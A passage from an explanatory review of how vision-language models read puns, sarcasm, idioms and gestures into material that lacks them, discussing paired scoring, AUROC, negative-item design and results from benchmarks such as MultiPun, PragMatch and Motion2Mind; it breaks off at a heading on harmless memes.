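Paired accuracy shows whether a model can tell a particular pun from its altered version, which separate rates for positive and negative items do not. It counts a matched pair as correct only when the model answers both items correctly. A model that guesses at random gets both right 25% of the time (½ × ½), and one that gives the same answer to everything scores 0%. Grouped accuracy applies the same rule to larger sets, so random guessing scores 12.5% on sets of three.

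*NaturalBench* (2024) popularized this kind of scoring for questions about images, adapting it from Winoground, an earlier test of matching images to captions. Each group has two similar photographs and two questions, and changing only the photograph or only the question changes the answer. Question accuracy requires the right answer to one question for both photographs, and image accuracy requires the right answers to both questions about one photograph. Group accuracy requires all four answers to be right, which happens by chance 6.25% of the time.

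The stricter scores showed weaknesses that ordinary accuracy had partly hidden. GPT-4o answered 81.6% of the individual questions correctly but only 39.6% of the groups. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the published results, scored 86.1% and 55.1%, while people scored 97.5% and 92.1%. *NaturalBench* attributes much of the gap to models repeating an answer, such as "yes", whatever the photograph shows.

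Each pun in MultiPun comes with two non-puns made from it, but Xu and colleagues score every item separately. If a group counted as correct only when all three items were right, Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct would score at most 1.5%. It rejected only about seven non-puns, and each correct group needs two, so it got at most three of the 194 groups right. Random guessing would give 12.5%.

A model can have low paired accuracy because it says "no" too often, as well as because it says "yes" too often. In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) gave models the same photograph with a sarcastic caption and with one that merely failed to match it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 13.4% of these pairs right because it called nearly everything "not sarcastic". A paired score should therefore appear next to the TPR and TNR, which show the direction of the errors.

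### Measuring separation without a threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model's scores separate positive from negative items whatever the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

An AUROC of 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Mukhametsharip and colleagues scored each yes/no question by the log-probability the model gave to "yes" minus the log-probability it gave to "no". Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 90.0% on the pairs where its paired accuracy was 13.4%. Its probability of "yes" was usually higher for sarcastic captions than for mismatched ones, but rarely high enough to change its answer.

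Under the assumptions behind d′, AUROC equals the normal cumulative probability of d′/√2, so GPT-5.1's d′ of 1.19 would correspond to an AUROC of about 80%. This is only an estimate from one pair of rates, whereas the sarcasm result comes from the scores themselves.

*NaturalBench* adjusted the threshold separately for each group, so that the model gave one answer to two of the four items and the opposite answer to the other two. GPT-4o's group accuracy rose from 40.5% to 75.6%. The gain shows that the model's probabilities contained much of the necessary information, but the adjustment isn't practical because a user with one picture and one question doesn't know how many answers should be "yes". Similarly, a high AUROC shows that a good threshold could help, but not that the model already gives reliable answers.

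Many commercial models do not provide the probabilities used to calculate AUROC, so *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* calculates it from the models' stated confidence instead. This works only if confidence is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, which is not always the case. In Zhang and Wang's location test, models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 83.8% of the false claims they accepted.

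### What makes a good negative item

All of these scores depend on the negative items. If the non-puns were photographs with unrelated captions, a model could reject them by detecting the mismatch between picture and words, and a high TNR would be weak evidence that it can tell puns from non-puns. A good negative item removes the cue for the pun and keeps as much of the rest of the original as possible.

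MultiPun includes two kinds of non-pun. Some captions state the hidden meaning directly, such as "We make a great romantic couple", to test whether a model reports a pun only when the caption contains an actual pun word. Other cartoons use an unrelated object, such as the bananas, to test whether a playful scene and a familiar sentence pattern are enough to mislead the model. The main results combine the two kinds, so the TNR does not show which kind is harder for a model.

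But both kinds change the caption, so a model could separate the puns from the non-puns without looking at the pictures. A third kind of negative item would keep the caption and change only the picture. For example, "I'm your biggest fan" is a visual pun when the picture shows an electric fan cheering in a stadium, but not when it shows an ordinary supporter. If every caption appeared once with a picture that completes the pun and once with one that does not, a model could not identify the puns from the captions alone.

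NaturalBench is balanced in this way, and a version of GPT-3.5 that could not see the images did no better than chance on it, even after training on half of the questions and answers. PragMatch balances only the photographs. Each photograph appears with a sarcastic caption, a literal description and a mismatched caption, so the photograph alone cannot reveal the answer, but the captions can. The sarcastic captions came from social media, and AI models wrote the other two kinds. More than a third of the sarcastic captions also contained a placeholder for a user's name. A text-only classifier trained on the captions labelled 99.6% of the items correctly.

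Paired scoring did not solve this problem. The same classifier had a paired accuracy of 99.3%, because the difference in style appeared in nearly every pair. Mukhametsharip and colleagues therefore treat their basic paired score as an upper limit on how well a model recognises the relation between image and caption. Before using a test set, researchers can check for cues like this by training a small classifier on the text alone, which takes little computation.

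A test can also be designed so that a shortcut leads to the wrong answer. Rayeed and colleagues asked 18 vision-language models whether two photographs showed the same animal. In the hardest version, photographs of different animals looked alike and photographs of the same animal looked different, so a model that relied on general appearance would usually be wrong. Seventeen of the models scored below chance.

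People also have to agree that the cue is absent. For NaturalBench, two annotators chose between two possible answers and "unanswerable", and the researchers kept an item only if both chose the correct answer. They had already removed about 800 of some 2,000 pairs of photographs because one caption could describe both. In a check of 400 PragMatch items, people identified all of the mismatched captions as not sarcastic but recognised only 71.5% of the sarcastic ones. That test's negative labels are therefore more reliable than its positive ones.

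Raw agreement can be misleading when most items are easy. While preparing their photographs, Zhang and Wang had a person and a vision model separately decide which of 429 images to keep. The two agreed on 80.0% of them, but kappa was only 0.185, because both kept most of the images and would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. In a test with few negative items, high overall agreement can similarly hide disagreement about those items.

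### Edits that should not change the answer

If every edited item in a test is negative, a model can succeed by detecting the edit. Hard positives guard against this because they are edited slightly without changing their meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the caption "cutting board next to pan". Replacing "next to" with "far from" makes the caption false and produces a hard negative, while replacing it with "near" produces a hard positive.

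One study tested the contrastive model CLIP and several versions that other researchers had trained on hard negatives. One version, DAC-LLM, preferred the original caption to a hard negative with a replaced word or phrase 87.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the original CLIP. When the test also required the hard positive to score above the hard negative, DAC-LLM fell to 48.9% and CLIP to 46.8%, which cut DAC-LLM's lead from 26 percentage points to 2.1. Chance on this stricter test is 33.3%, and people scored 97%.

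Kamath and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which every small edit made the caption wrong. The model could therefore reduce its training loss by giving low scores to edited captions in general. DAC-LLM's average score fell from 0.160 for the original captions to 0.134 for the hard negatives and 0.131 for the hard positives. When the researchers trained CLIP on both kinds of edit, its accuracy on the stricter test rose to 58.0%, which was higher than DAC-LLM's but still far below people's.

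These results concern models that score matches rather than write answers, but the same shortcut could affect a pun test. All of MultiPun's non-puns are altered versions of its puns, and a model trained on such items might learn to recognise the alterations. A hard positive for "We make a great pear" could be "We make a wonderful pear", with the same picture. It has to keep "pear" because the pun depends on the word's sound. "Fruit" would still describe the picture correctly, but it would remove the pun and make the item a negative.

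Mukhametsharip and colleagues included a similar control for sarcasm. They added surface features such as "lol" or a hashtag to captions that were not sarcastic, and removed them from captions that were. Three people reviewed 150 of the additions and judged by majority that 94% left the correct label unchanged. A model that changes its answer after such an edit is responding to the caption's style, even if it correctly judged the unedited caption not sarcastic.

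## How often do models find puns that are not there?

The 11 models that Xu and colleagues tested accepted most of MultiPun's non-puns as puns when asked for a true-or-false answer. On average, they rejected 19% of the non-puns made from homophonic puns and 14% of those made from homographic puns, which use two meanings of a single word. Each model accepted more than 90% of the real puns. The researchers designed the non-puns to resemble puns, so these rates do not show how often a model would wrongly report a pun in an ordinary captioned picture.

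### Building MultiPun

MultiPun contains 445 puns (194 homophonic and 251 homographic) and 890 non-puns, two for each pun. Xu and colleagues started from words rather than from existing jokes. For the homophonic puns, they searched a pronouncing dictionary for pairs of words that sound the same but are spelled differently, such as "pear" and "pair". Both words had to score above 3 on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic measure of word frequency, meaning they occur more than about once per million words. The word for the caption also had to name something that a picture can show, such as an animal or a tool.

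For the homographic puns, the researchers needed nouns with two unrelated meanings, such as "fan". They set a higher frequency threshold of 3.8 (about six occurrences per million words) and looked up each noun's three most common meanings in WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One meaning had to be easy to draw, and the two had to have a path similarity below 0.1. The standard formula is

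path similarity = 1 / (d + 1)

where d is the number of links between the two meanings in WordNet's hierarchy, so the meanings had to be at least ten links apart. The researchers also excluded pairs of natural things, such as an apple tree and its fruit.

For each pair of meanings, GPT-4o then wrote a caption, a picture description and an explanation of the joke. The picture had to show the literal object acting out the hidden meaning, like the electric fan cheering in a stadium. OpenAI's image generator, GPT-image-1, drew the pictures, and the researchers replaced any that did not match the descriptions. They also removed items whose explanations were too similar to others.

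They then made the two kinds of non-pun from each pun. Explicative substitution states the hidden meaning outright ("We make a great romantic couple"), and random substitution puts an unrelated object, such as the bananas, into both the caption and a new picture.

The three doctoral students who reviewed the items (Fleiss' kappa 0.78) checked, among other things, that each pun had a double meaning and that each non-pun had lost it. Each spent about eight hours reviewing, an average of at most 22 seconds for each of the 1,335 final items. Reviewers could notice an obvious second joke in that time, but might miss a subtle one.

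### Detection and localisation

In the detection task, the prompt describes the model as an expert on "multimodal puns" and asks whether the image and caption form one, without defining the term. In the localisation task, the model must also name the pun word and the hidden word, and the prompt defines both kinds of pun. Each cell below gives the true-positive rate followed by the true-negative rate, in percent.

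| Model | Detection, homophonic | Detection, homographic | Localisation, homophonic | Localisation, homographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93.3 / 37.9 | 95.6 / 24.3 | 88.7 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.3 / 33.2 | 95.6 / 21.1 | 92.3 / 58.2 | 88.8 / 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.9 / 26.8 | 98.4 / 20.9 | 97.4 / 25.0 | 99.6 / 22.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4 / 13.4 | 99.2 / 10.2 | 99.0 / 7.2 | 99.6 / 4.6 |
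| Llama 4 Scout | 91.2 / 42.3 | 91.2 / 34.1 | 93.3 / 40.7 | 83.7 / 35.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 92.3 / 19.3 | 96.8 / 14.7 | 79.9 / 48.7 | 68.1 / 49.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct | 99.0 / 1.8 | 100 / 2.8 | 98.5 / 6.7 | 99.6 / 5.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B | 96.9 / 2.3 | 98.0 / 2.4 | 86.6 / 7.2 | 92.8 / 10.2 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 96.9 / 12.4 | 95.6 / 9.2 | 88.7 / 56.7 | 84.1 / 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 99.0 / 5.4 | 98.0 / 4.8 | 98.5 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 11.8 |
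| Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking | 99.0 / 10.6 | 99.2 / 7.8 | 100 / 16.5 | 100 / 15.1 |

Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, had the highest true-negative rates in detection, at 42.3% and 34.1%. Both are below the 50% expected from random guessing, though random guessing would also miss half of the puns.

Nine of the 11 models rejected a smaller share of non-puns in the homographic set, and the other two rejected almost none in either set. One possible reason is that most common nouns have several meanings, so a model can find a second meaning more easily than a matching sound. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two sets also differ in their words and pictures.

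Localisation helped some models much more than others. GPT-5.1's true-negative rate for homophonic puns rose from 37.9% to 76.8%, while its true-positive rate fell by less than five points. It separated puns from non-puns better (sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.19 to 1.94) and was less biased towards answering "pun" (its threshold, c, moved from −0.90 to −0.24). GPT-4o, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and GLM-4.1V gained at least 25 points on the same non-puns. Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout did slightly worse than in detection.

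Claude accepted 92.8% of the non-puns as puns. These errors did not come from a general inability to analyse puns, because Claude correctly named the hidden word in 82.8% of the real homophonic puns that it accepted.

### Jokes that are not puns

A cartoon of two hugging bananas captioned "You are my banana mate" still looks like a joke. The caption plays on "soul mate", which some people might loosely call a pun. The detection prompt did not exclude this loose use, and an answer of only "true" or "false" could not indicate that the cartoon was another kind of joke. Some false positives may therefore come from a broad definition of "pun" rather than from an invented similarity in sound or second meaning.

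Another problem is that the captions that state the hidden meaning probably kept their original pictures, so the pun may still work. A viewer who sees two dates (the fruit) above the caption "It's our first romantic meeting" may still think of the word "date" and get the joke from the picture. Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct explained this cartoon wrongly, but a "yes" to the detection question would be defensible.

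Although the published results combine the two kinds of non-pun, the overall rates limit how much this problem can explain. There are equal numbers of each kind, so the overall false-positive rate F is the average of the rate for stated meanings, Fₛ, and the rate for random objects, Fᵣ:

F = ½ (Fₛ + Fᵣ)

Fₛ cannot exceed 1, so Fᵣ must be at least 2F − 1. Even if a model accepted every caption that stated the hidden meaning, it must have accepted at least this share of the cartoons with random objects. For homophonic puns, the minimum is 24% for GPT-5.1, 46% for Gemini 3 Pro, 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96% for Qwen3-VL-30B-Instruct.

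The definitions in the localisation prompt do not fully settle what counts as a pun either. They describe a homophonic pun as a caption containing a word that sounds like another word with a different spelling and meaning. Taken literally, this includes "We make a great banana", because "great" sounds like "grate". The explanation task has a stricter definition, which requires the picture and caption to support both meanings. In that task, Gemini 3 Pro rejected 68.6% of the homophonic non-puns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still accepted about 65% of them.

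The missing definition may therefore explain many of the "yes" answers in detection, especially those of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. It does not explain the errors that remained under the stricter definition, or false statements about English such as Gemini's claim that "banana" sounds like "soul".

### Spoiled puns without pictures

Models make the same kind of error when there is no absurd picture. Zangari, Marcuzzo and colleagues took 200 text puns, half on similar-sounding words and half on words with two meanings, and spoiled each one in four ways. In "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", they replaced "dragon" with "wyvern" (a similar creature), "prolong" (a synonym of the hidden phrase), "brag gone" (a similar sound) or "tick" (a random word). The spoiled puns, the originals and 100 randomly generated sentences make up a test set of 1,100 items called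 PunBreak.

Two of these changes resemble those in MultiPun. With no definition in the prompt, GPT-4o rejected 23.2% of the sentences that used a synonym of the hidden word and 23.8% of those that used a random word. The same version of GPT-4o rejected 33.2% of the homophonic and 21.1% of the homographic non-puns in MultiPun's detection task. The similar rates suggest that the playful drawings are not the main cause of GPT-4o's errors, though the two tests use different puns.

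PunBreak also helps to explain the localisation results. MultiPun's localisation task both adds a definition and asks for the pun's words, so its results do not show which change helped. Zangari and colleagues tested one prompt with a definition and six examples, and another that also asked for the pun word and the hidden word. The table shows the share of spoiled puns that each model rejected, averaged across the four ways of spoiling them.

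| Model | No definition | Definition and examples | Also names the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.7% | 22.9% | 46.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.8% | 28.9% | 39.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.3% | 19.7% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.2% | 25.4% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 16.6% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.6% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| Mistral 3 24B | 41.0% | 17.3% | 11.5% |

The definition and examples raised GPT-4o's rate by about six points, and asking for the words raised it by another 24. Three models did worse with the definition and examples, though Llama 3.3 70B's rate fell by less than one point. A missing definition is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors on spoiled puns.

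A definition can still help models reject plainer sentences. Without one, Qwen2.5-72B accepted about 41% of the randomly generated sentences as puns, a rate that is hard to explain by their resemblance to jokes. With the definition and examples, the rate fell to 10%, but the model still accepted about 80% of the spoiled puns.

The models' reasons for accepting spoiled puns were also often wrong. Five native English speakers examined 80 false positives from each of three models. In 66 of its 80 answers, GPT-4o claimed at least one meaning that the sentence did not support. In 50, the two words that supposedly formed the pun were not similar in sound or spelling.

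A few of the spoiled puns are less clear-cut. One sentence asks whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be "worse than his octet", and DeepSeek-R1 named "bite" as the hidden word. An octet is a byte, and "byte" sounds like "bite", so a reader who knows computing terms can work out the original joke. The annotator still judged that the sentence contained no pun on those two words.

The non-puns in PunnyPattern, the other test set from Zangari and colleagues, need not be absurd. The set has 600 puns and 600 non-puns built on six common joke patterns, such as "I used to be … but". One pun reads "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke", and its non-pun version ends with "chaotic" instead. In an older collection of puns and non-puns, 171 of the 173 test sentences with these patterns were puns, so a model could do well on them by recognising the pattern alone. On PunnyPattern,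 where half the sentences are puns, the models' precision was about 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on the older collection.

### Other tests with pictures

Some earlier tests of puns with pictures could not measure over-interpretation because they contained only puns. *Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced UNPIE, a set of 1,000 English puns with pictures that illustrate both meanings. Models had to find the pun in a sentence, match a translation to a picture of one meaning, or reconstruct the English pun from a translation. With the picture, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of the homographic puns and 94.0% of the puns on different words. But a model that found a pun in every sentence it read could do equally well.

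*PUNMEMECN* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes 653 Chinese pun memes and 1,306 memes without puns, although the MultiPun paper lists it among the benchmarks that lack such negative items. For each pun, the researchers found one non-pun with a similar picture and another with a similar caption. In one pun meme, a picture of a burger accompanies an idiom about making trouble after eating too much. The caption replaces the character for "full" with the identically pronounced character for "burger".

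The prompt defined a pun meme as one whose caption deliberately uses a word's sound or multiple meanings, with at least one meaning connected to the picture, but the results still varied widely.

| Model, given only the image | Puns accepted (TPR) | Non-puns rejected (TNR) |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5-78B | 85.3% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 96.0% | 51.7% |
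| GPT-4o | 98.6% | 35.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 94.8% | 5.3% |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 99.8% | 0.1% |

On a random sample of 200 questions, people who had not labelled the memes accepted 94.0% of the puns and rejected 95.0% of the non-puns. The distinction was therefore clear to people, at least with this definition and these memes. Xu, Sheng and colleagues report no human score for MultiPun, so it does not allow a similar comparison.

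Difficulty reading the text in the image explains only some of the errors. When Xu, Yuan and colleagues also typed the caption into the prompt, the share of non-puns that LLaVA-OneVision-72B correctly rejected rose from 5.3% to 61.3%. GPT-4o's rate barely changed, at 37.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted more of the real puns (97.4%) but rejected fewer of the non-puns (51.0%).

### Models released in 2026

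Xu and colleagues presented MultiPun at a conference in July 2026, but the newest models they tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025. There appear to be no published MultiPun results for models released in 2026. Newer models may be better at telling puns from non-puns, but that alone would not remove a bias towards answering "pun". Claude Fable 5, for example, had the highest sensitivity in the portrait study by Kim and colleagues but was still biased towards answering "AI".

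## Do models read sarcasm, hate or feeling into plain material?

Some models do, but the pattern is less uniform than with puns. Every model in MultiPun's detection task labelled items as puns too readily. With sarcasm, several models almost never apply the label, while others apply it to everything. Results for gestures are closer to those for puns, and results for hateful memes vary with the model and the language.

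### A mismatch that nobody intended

Sarcastic captions often clash with their pictures, but a clash alone does not make a caption sarcastic. PragMatch, the test set by Mukhametsharip and colleagues, separates sarcasm from mismatch by giving each of its 1,000 images a sarcastic caption, a literal one and a mismatched one. For a picture of a traffic jam, these might be "Love my relaxing drive home", "Cars stand in three lanes on a motorway" and "Buses stand outside a stadium".

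The sarcastic captions and their images come from MMSD2.0, a cleaned-up collection of Twitter posts. To find a mismatched caption, the researchers used CLIP to pick the five images that looked most like the original. A second program measured how similar the situations in the images were. The researchers chose an image with a low to moderate score and used its literal description as the mismatched caption.

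A model could separate sarcastic captions from literal ones just by noticing whether the words and picture disagree. The mismatched caption about the buses is the control for this shortcut. It disagrees with the picture but expresses no attitude, so a model that treats disagreement as sarcasm will mistake a wrong description for an intentional remark.

The researchers asked the models "Is the caption sarcastic with respect to the image?" and gave them no examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each kind of caption, then the percentage of images for which a model got two or all three captions right.

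| | Sarcastic | Mismatched | Literal | Sarcastic and mismatched | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 84.8 | 13.4 | 5.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 39.2 | 10.2 | 2.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 43.1 | 50.6 | 19.0 |
| Phi-3.5-vision (4.2B) | 78.9 | 70.1 | 73.3 | 52.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.6 | 86.3 | 83.2 | 73.9 | 63.7 |
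| People (400 items) | 71.5 | 100 | 93.5 | 71.5 | 67.5 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

InternVL2.5-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics2-8B rejected nearly all of the mismatched captions, but also most of the sarcastic ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's threshold on these two kinds of caption comes to c = +1.8, a strong bias towards answering "no", whereas GPT-5.1 was biased towards "yes" on puns.

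LLaVA-v1.6-7B called 57% of the literal captions sarcastic, but it correctly judged 86% of the mismatched captions not sarcastic. Mukhametsharip and colleagues explain the errors on literal captions as a habit of treating any conflict between image and text as sarcasm. Their own figures don't fit that explanation, because the mismatched captions conflict with the image and the literal ones don't. Idefics2-8B also called most of the literal captions sarcastic (61%), but only about 10% of the sarcastic ones.

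Some of the errors may come from the images, which were all taken from sarcastic posts. The prompt for the literal captions called for a brief mention of any writing in the picture, so a literal caption might repeat a sarcastic line printed there. This could explain only a small part of the errors, though, because people judged 93.5% of the literal captions not sarcastic.

The errors on literal captions also depended on the data. The researchers rebuilt the test from another part of MMSD2.0 and from SarcNet, a smaller sarcasm collection. LLaVA-v1.6-7B called 41% and 18% of the literal captions in these sets sarcastic, respectively, and Idefics2-8B only 9% and 2%. Idefics2-8B and the other two models missed sarcastic captions more consistently across datasets. None of the three recognised more than 37% of them in either new set.

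Qwen3-VL-32B came close to the human scores. Its sensitivity on sarcastic and mismatched captions was about 2.2, and its threshold was almost exactly neutral. Size alone does not explain its success, because Phi-3.5-vision is smaller than the four weakest models and got all three captions right far more often than they did. The human scores are uncertain, because the two annotators agreed on 77.5% of their sarcasm judgements, with a kappa of 0.52.

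### What "lol" does to an unrelated caption

Since a text-only classifier can solve most of PragMatch from the captions' style, the researchers also added three kinds of surface feature to the mismatched captions and left everything else the same. The first column below gives the percentage that each model correctly called "not sarcastic" before the edits, and the other columns give the percentage afterwards.

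| Model | Unedited | Words such as "lol" | Hashtags, capitals and similar | False claim about text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 98.0 | 91.0 | 94.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.3 | 78.9 | 88.3 | 76.1 |
| Idefics2-8B | 96.7 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.3 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 85.9 | 40.4 | 50.7 | 9.4 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 70.1 | 11.9 | 80.9 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.3 | 23.9 | 84.2 | 63.5 |

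Qwen3-VL-32B, the best model on the unedited captions, called about three-quarters of them sarcastic after a word such as "lol", "haha", "wow", "great" or "ironic" was added. The published figures do not give separate results for each word. Although "lol" can mark a joke, it does not by itself make a wrong description of a picture sarcastic. Reviewers judged that 96% of the edits left the correct answer unchanged.

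The last column measures something slightly different, because the researchers added a sentence falsely claiming that the image contained the words "Yeah, right." Those words would have been good evidence of sarcasm, so a model that accepted the claim had some reason to answer yes. Its mistake was accepting a claim it could have checked against the image. Phi-3.5-vision made this mistake on nearly every item.

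InternVL2.5-8B and Idefics2-8B answered "no" to almost every sarcastic and mismatched caption before the edits, which may explain why they look robust in this table. A model that rarely reports sarcasm will lose few correct rejections unless the edits overcome its general tendency to answer "no".

### One set of posts, several questions

A model's lean can also reverse when the form of the question changes. *Seeing Sarcasm Through Different Eyes* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models on 2,409 image-text pairs from MMSD2.0, 1,037 of them sarcastic. The models answered directly whether each pair was sarcastic. Separately, they rated from 0 to 1 how well a sarcastic reading fitted, and then how well a literal reading fitted. Both rating prompts included a warning that the requested reading might be implausible. Each task had three wordings, and the researchers took the majority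 result.

The false-positive rate, or how often a model counts a sincere post as sarcastic, depends on which rule is applied to these answers. The table shows the rate under each rule for four of the models, calculated from the published results.

| Rule for counting a post as sarcastic | Qwen2-VL-72B | InternVL2-76B | InternVL2-8B | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "sarcastic" | 14.7% | 22.7% | 100% | 6.5% |
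| Sarcastic reading scores above 0.5 | 45.8% | 34.5% | 67.2% | 4.8% |
| Literal reading scores below 0.5 | 5.1% | 11.2% | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| Sarcastic reading scores higher than literal | 9.0% | 9.5% | 10.0% | 2.3% |

InternVL2-8B called every post sarcastic when asked directly, but it scored the sarcastic reading higher for only 10% of the sincere ones. When prompted for a sarcastic reading, Qwen2-VL-72B rated it fairly convincing for almost half of the sincere posts, although it usually rated the literal reading even higher. Llama 3.2 11B gave both readings low scores, so its 94.4% reflects a tendency to score low rather than a judgment that the posts were sarcastic.

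When the researchers compared the two scores, all 12 models leaned towards the literal reading. The models labelled between 2% and 23% of the sincere posts as sarcastic, and each missed more than half of the real sarcasm. Chen and colleagues conclude that literal understanding is the models' default. This conclusion is too strong for the direct question, where five of the 12 models called 65% to 100% of the sincere posts sarcastic. Three of the five were small, with 2 billion parameters, but the other two had 7 or 8 billion.

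When Qwen2-VL-7B was given "neutral" as a third answer, it called only about 930 of the posts either sarcastic or sincere, and all but one of those sarcastic. It called 19% of the sincere posts sarcastic, compared with 28% when it had to choose between two answers. The model seems to have used "neutral" for posts it would otherwise have called sincere, and for some it would otherwise have called sarcastic.

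The prompt's wording may also explain a contrast with PragMatch. InternVL2-8B answered yes to everything, while its successor, InternVL2.5-8B, answered no to nearly everything. PragMatch used a one-sentence question, whereas Chen and colleagues instructed the model to look for irony, exaggeration, contradictions and subtle signs of sarcasm before answering. The studies also used different sets of captions, so it is unclear whether the new version, the prompt or the data caused the difference.

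Accuracy alone would not reveal any of this. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (Basnet, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that BLIP2, an early open model, was 53% accurate on MMSD2.0 and 43% on SarcNet. About 53% of the posts in MMSD2.0 and 44% of those in SarcNet are not sarcastic, so a program that always answered "no" would get almost the same scores.

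### Literal pictures of figurative phrases

Further evidence against a general pull towards hidden meanings comes from idioms. Wei He (2026), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, tested eight models on 100 English compounds such as "night owl" and "eye candy". Each compound had one picture of its literal meaning and one of its idiomatic meaning. For "night owl", these would be a bird and a person who stays up late. The models received the phrase without any context, and the study measured how well each picture fitted it:

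b(t) = S(v_lit, t) − S(v_id, t)

Here t is the phrase, v_lit and v_id are the literal and idiomatic pictures, and S is the model's score for how well a picture fits the phrase. A positive b means the model scored the literal picture higher. For the detailed pictures of "night owl", InternVL3-78B gave the literal one 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55, so b was 0.37.

The median b was positive for all eight models. It was +0.058 for GPT-5, +0.064 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, between +0.13 and +0.17 for three open vision-language models, and about +0.25 for three contrastive models. These groups are not directly comparable because S was a stated confidence for GPT-5 and Claude, a probability of "yes" for the open models, and a similarity between vectors for the contrastive models.

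The preference weakened when flat, icon-like drawings replaced the detailed images. GPT-5's median fell to +0.014, and InternVL3's fell from +0.131 to +0.072. According to the study, realistic detail may draw models towards the literal meaning, although the drawings also differ in style and composition.

The result is compatible with the findings on puns. The test measures which of two real meanings a model prefers. Both pictures are legitimate readings of "night owl", so a model has no chance to report a meaning that isn't there. A model could prefer the bird here and still report a second meaning in "We make a great banana", which has only one.

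### Gestures that mean nothing

The evidence of over-interpretation is clearer for body language. Motion2Mind, the test set by Lee and colleagues, contains 1,022 items with 222 kinds of gesture and 397 mental states. The researchers took four-second clips from almost 500 hours of sitcoms, films and reality shows. Qwen2.5-VL-32B wrote the first descriptions. The researchers found that automatic methods tended to give every gesture a meaning, so human annotators chose the final meaning from a dictionary of body language or marked the gesture "invalid".

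In the explanation task, a model receives the clip, up to a minute of dialogue and the name of the gesture, so it does not have to find the gesture. It then chooses one of four answers. Calling a meaningful gesture invalid counts as under-interpretation.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each kind of gesture. It leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose published scores are inconsistent with one another.

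| | Meaningful gestures | Invalid gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology experts | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Non-experts | 63.3 | 73.3 |
| o1 | 64.9 | 50.6 |
| GPT-4o | 64.9 | 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 65.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.1 | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 57.3 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 66.0 | 29.5 |
| InternVL3-2B | 51.3 | 6.5 |

Most of the models explained meaningful gestures about as well as non-experts did, but they were much worse at recognising that a gesture meant nothing. Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned a meaning to every invalid gesture, and the 7B and 32B versions did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 25%. The human percentages come from 50 items, but the gap is too large for the small sample to matter much.

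Lee and colleagues report that over-interpretation far outnumbered under-interpretation, even though most of the gestures were meaningful. Their scores show how lopsided the errors were. If w is the share of meaningful gestures, o1's overall score of 62.5% gives

62.5 = 64.9w + 50.6(1 − w)

so w is about 0.83, and only about one gesture in six was invalid. Qwen2.5-VL-32B over-interpreted 70% of these, or about 12% of all items. Its under-interpretations were fewer than that, so it called less than 14% of the meaningful gestures invalid.

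Larger models did better, but not with every increase in size. The 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL did far worse on invalid gestures than the 7B version, but the 32B version did no better than the 7B. The smallest models also gave meaningful gestures the wrong meaning more often.

Lack of knowledge about body language is probably not the cause. In a separate test without video, large language models matched gestures to the dictionary's meanings better than the psychologists did. But the dictionary lists about five meanings for each gesture, and knowing them all does not help a model decide that none applies. When someone is just sitting forward in a chair, that knowledge may even make it easier for the model to find a wrong meaning.

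### Harmless memes

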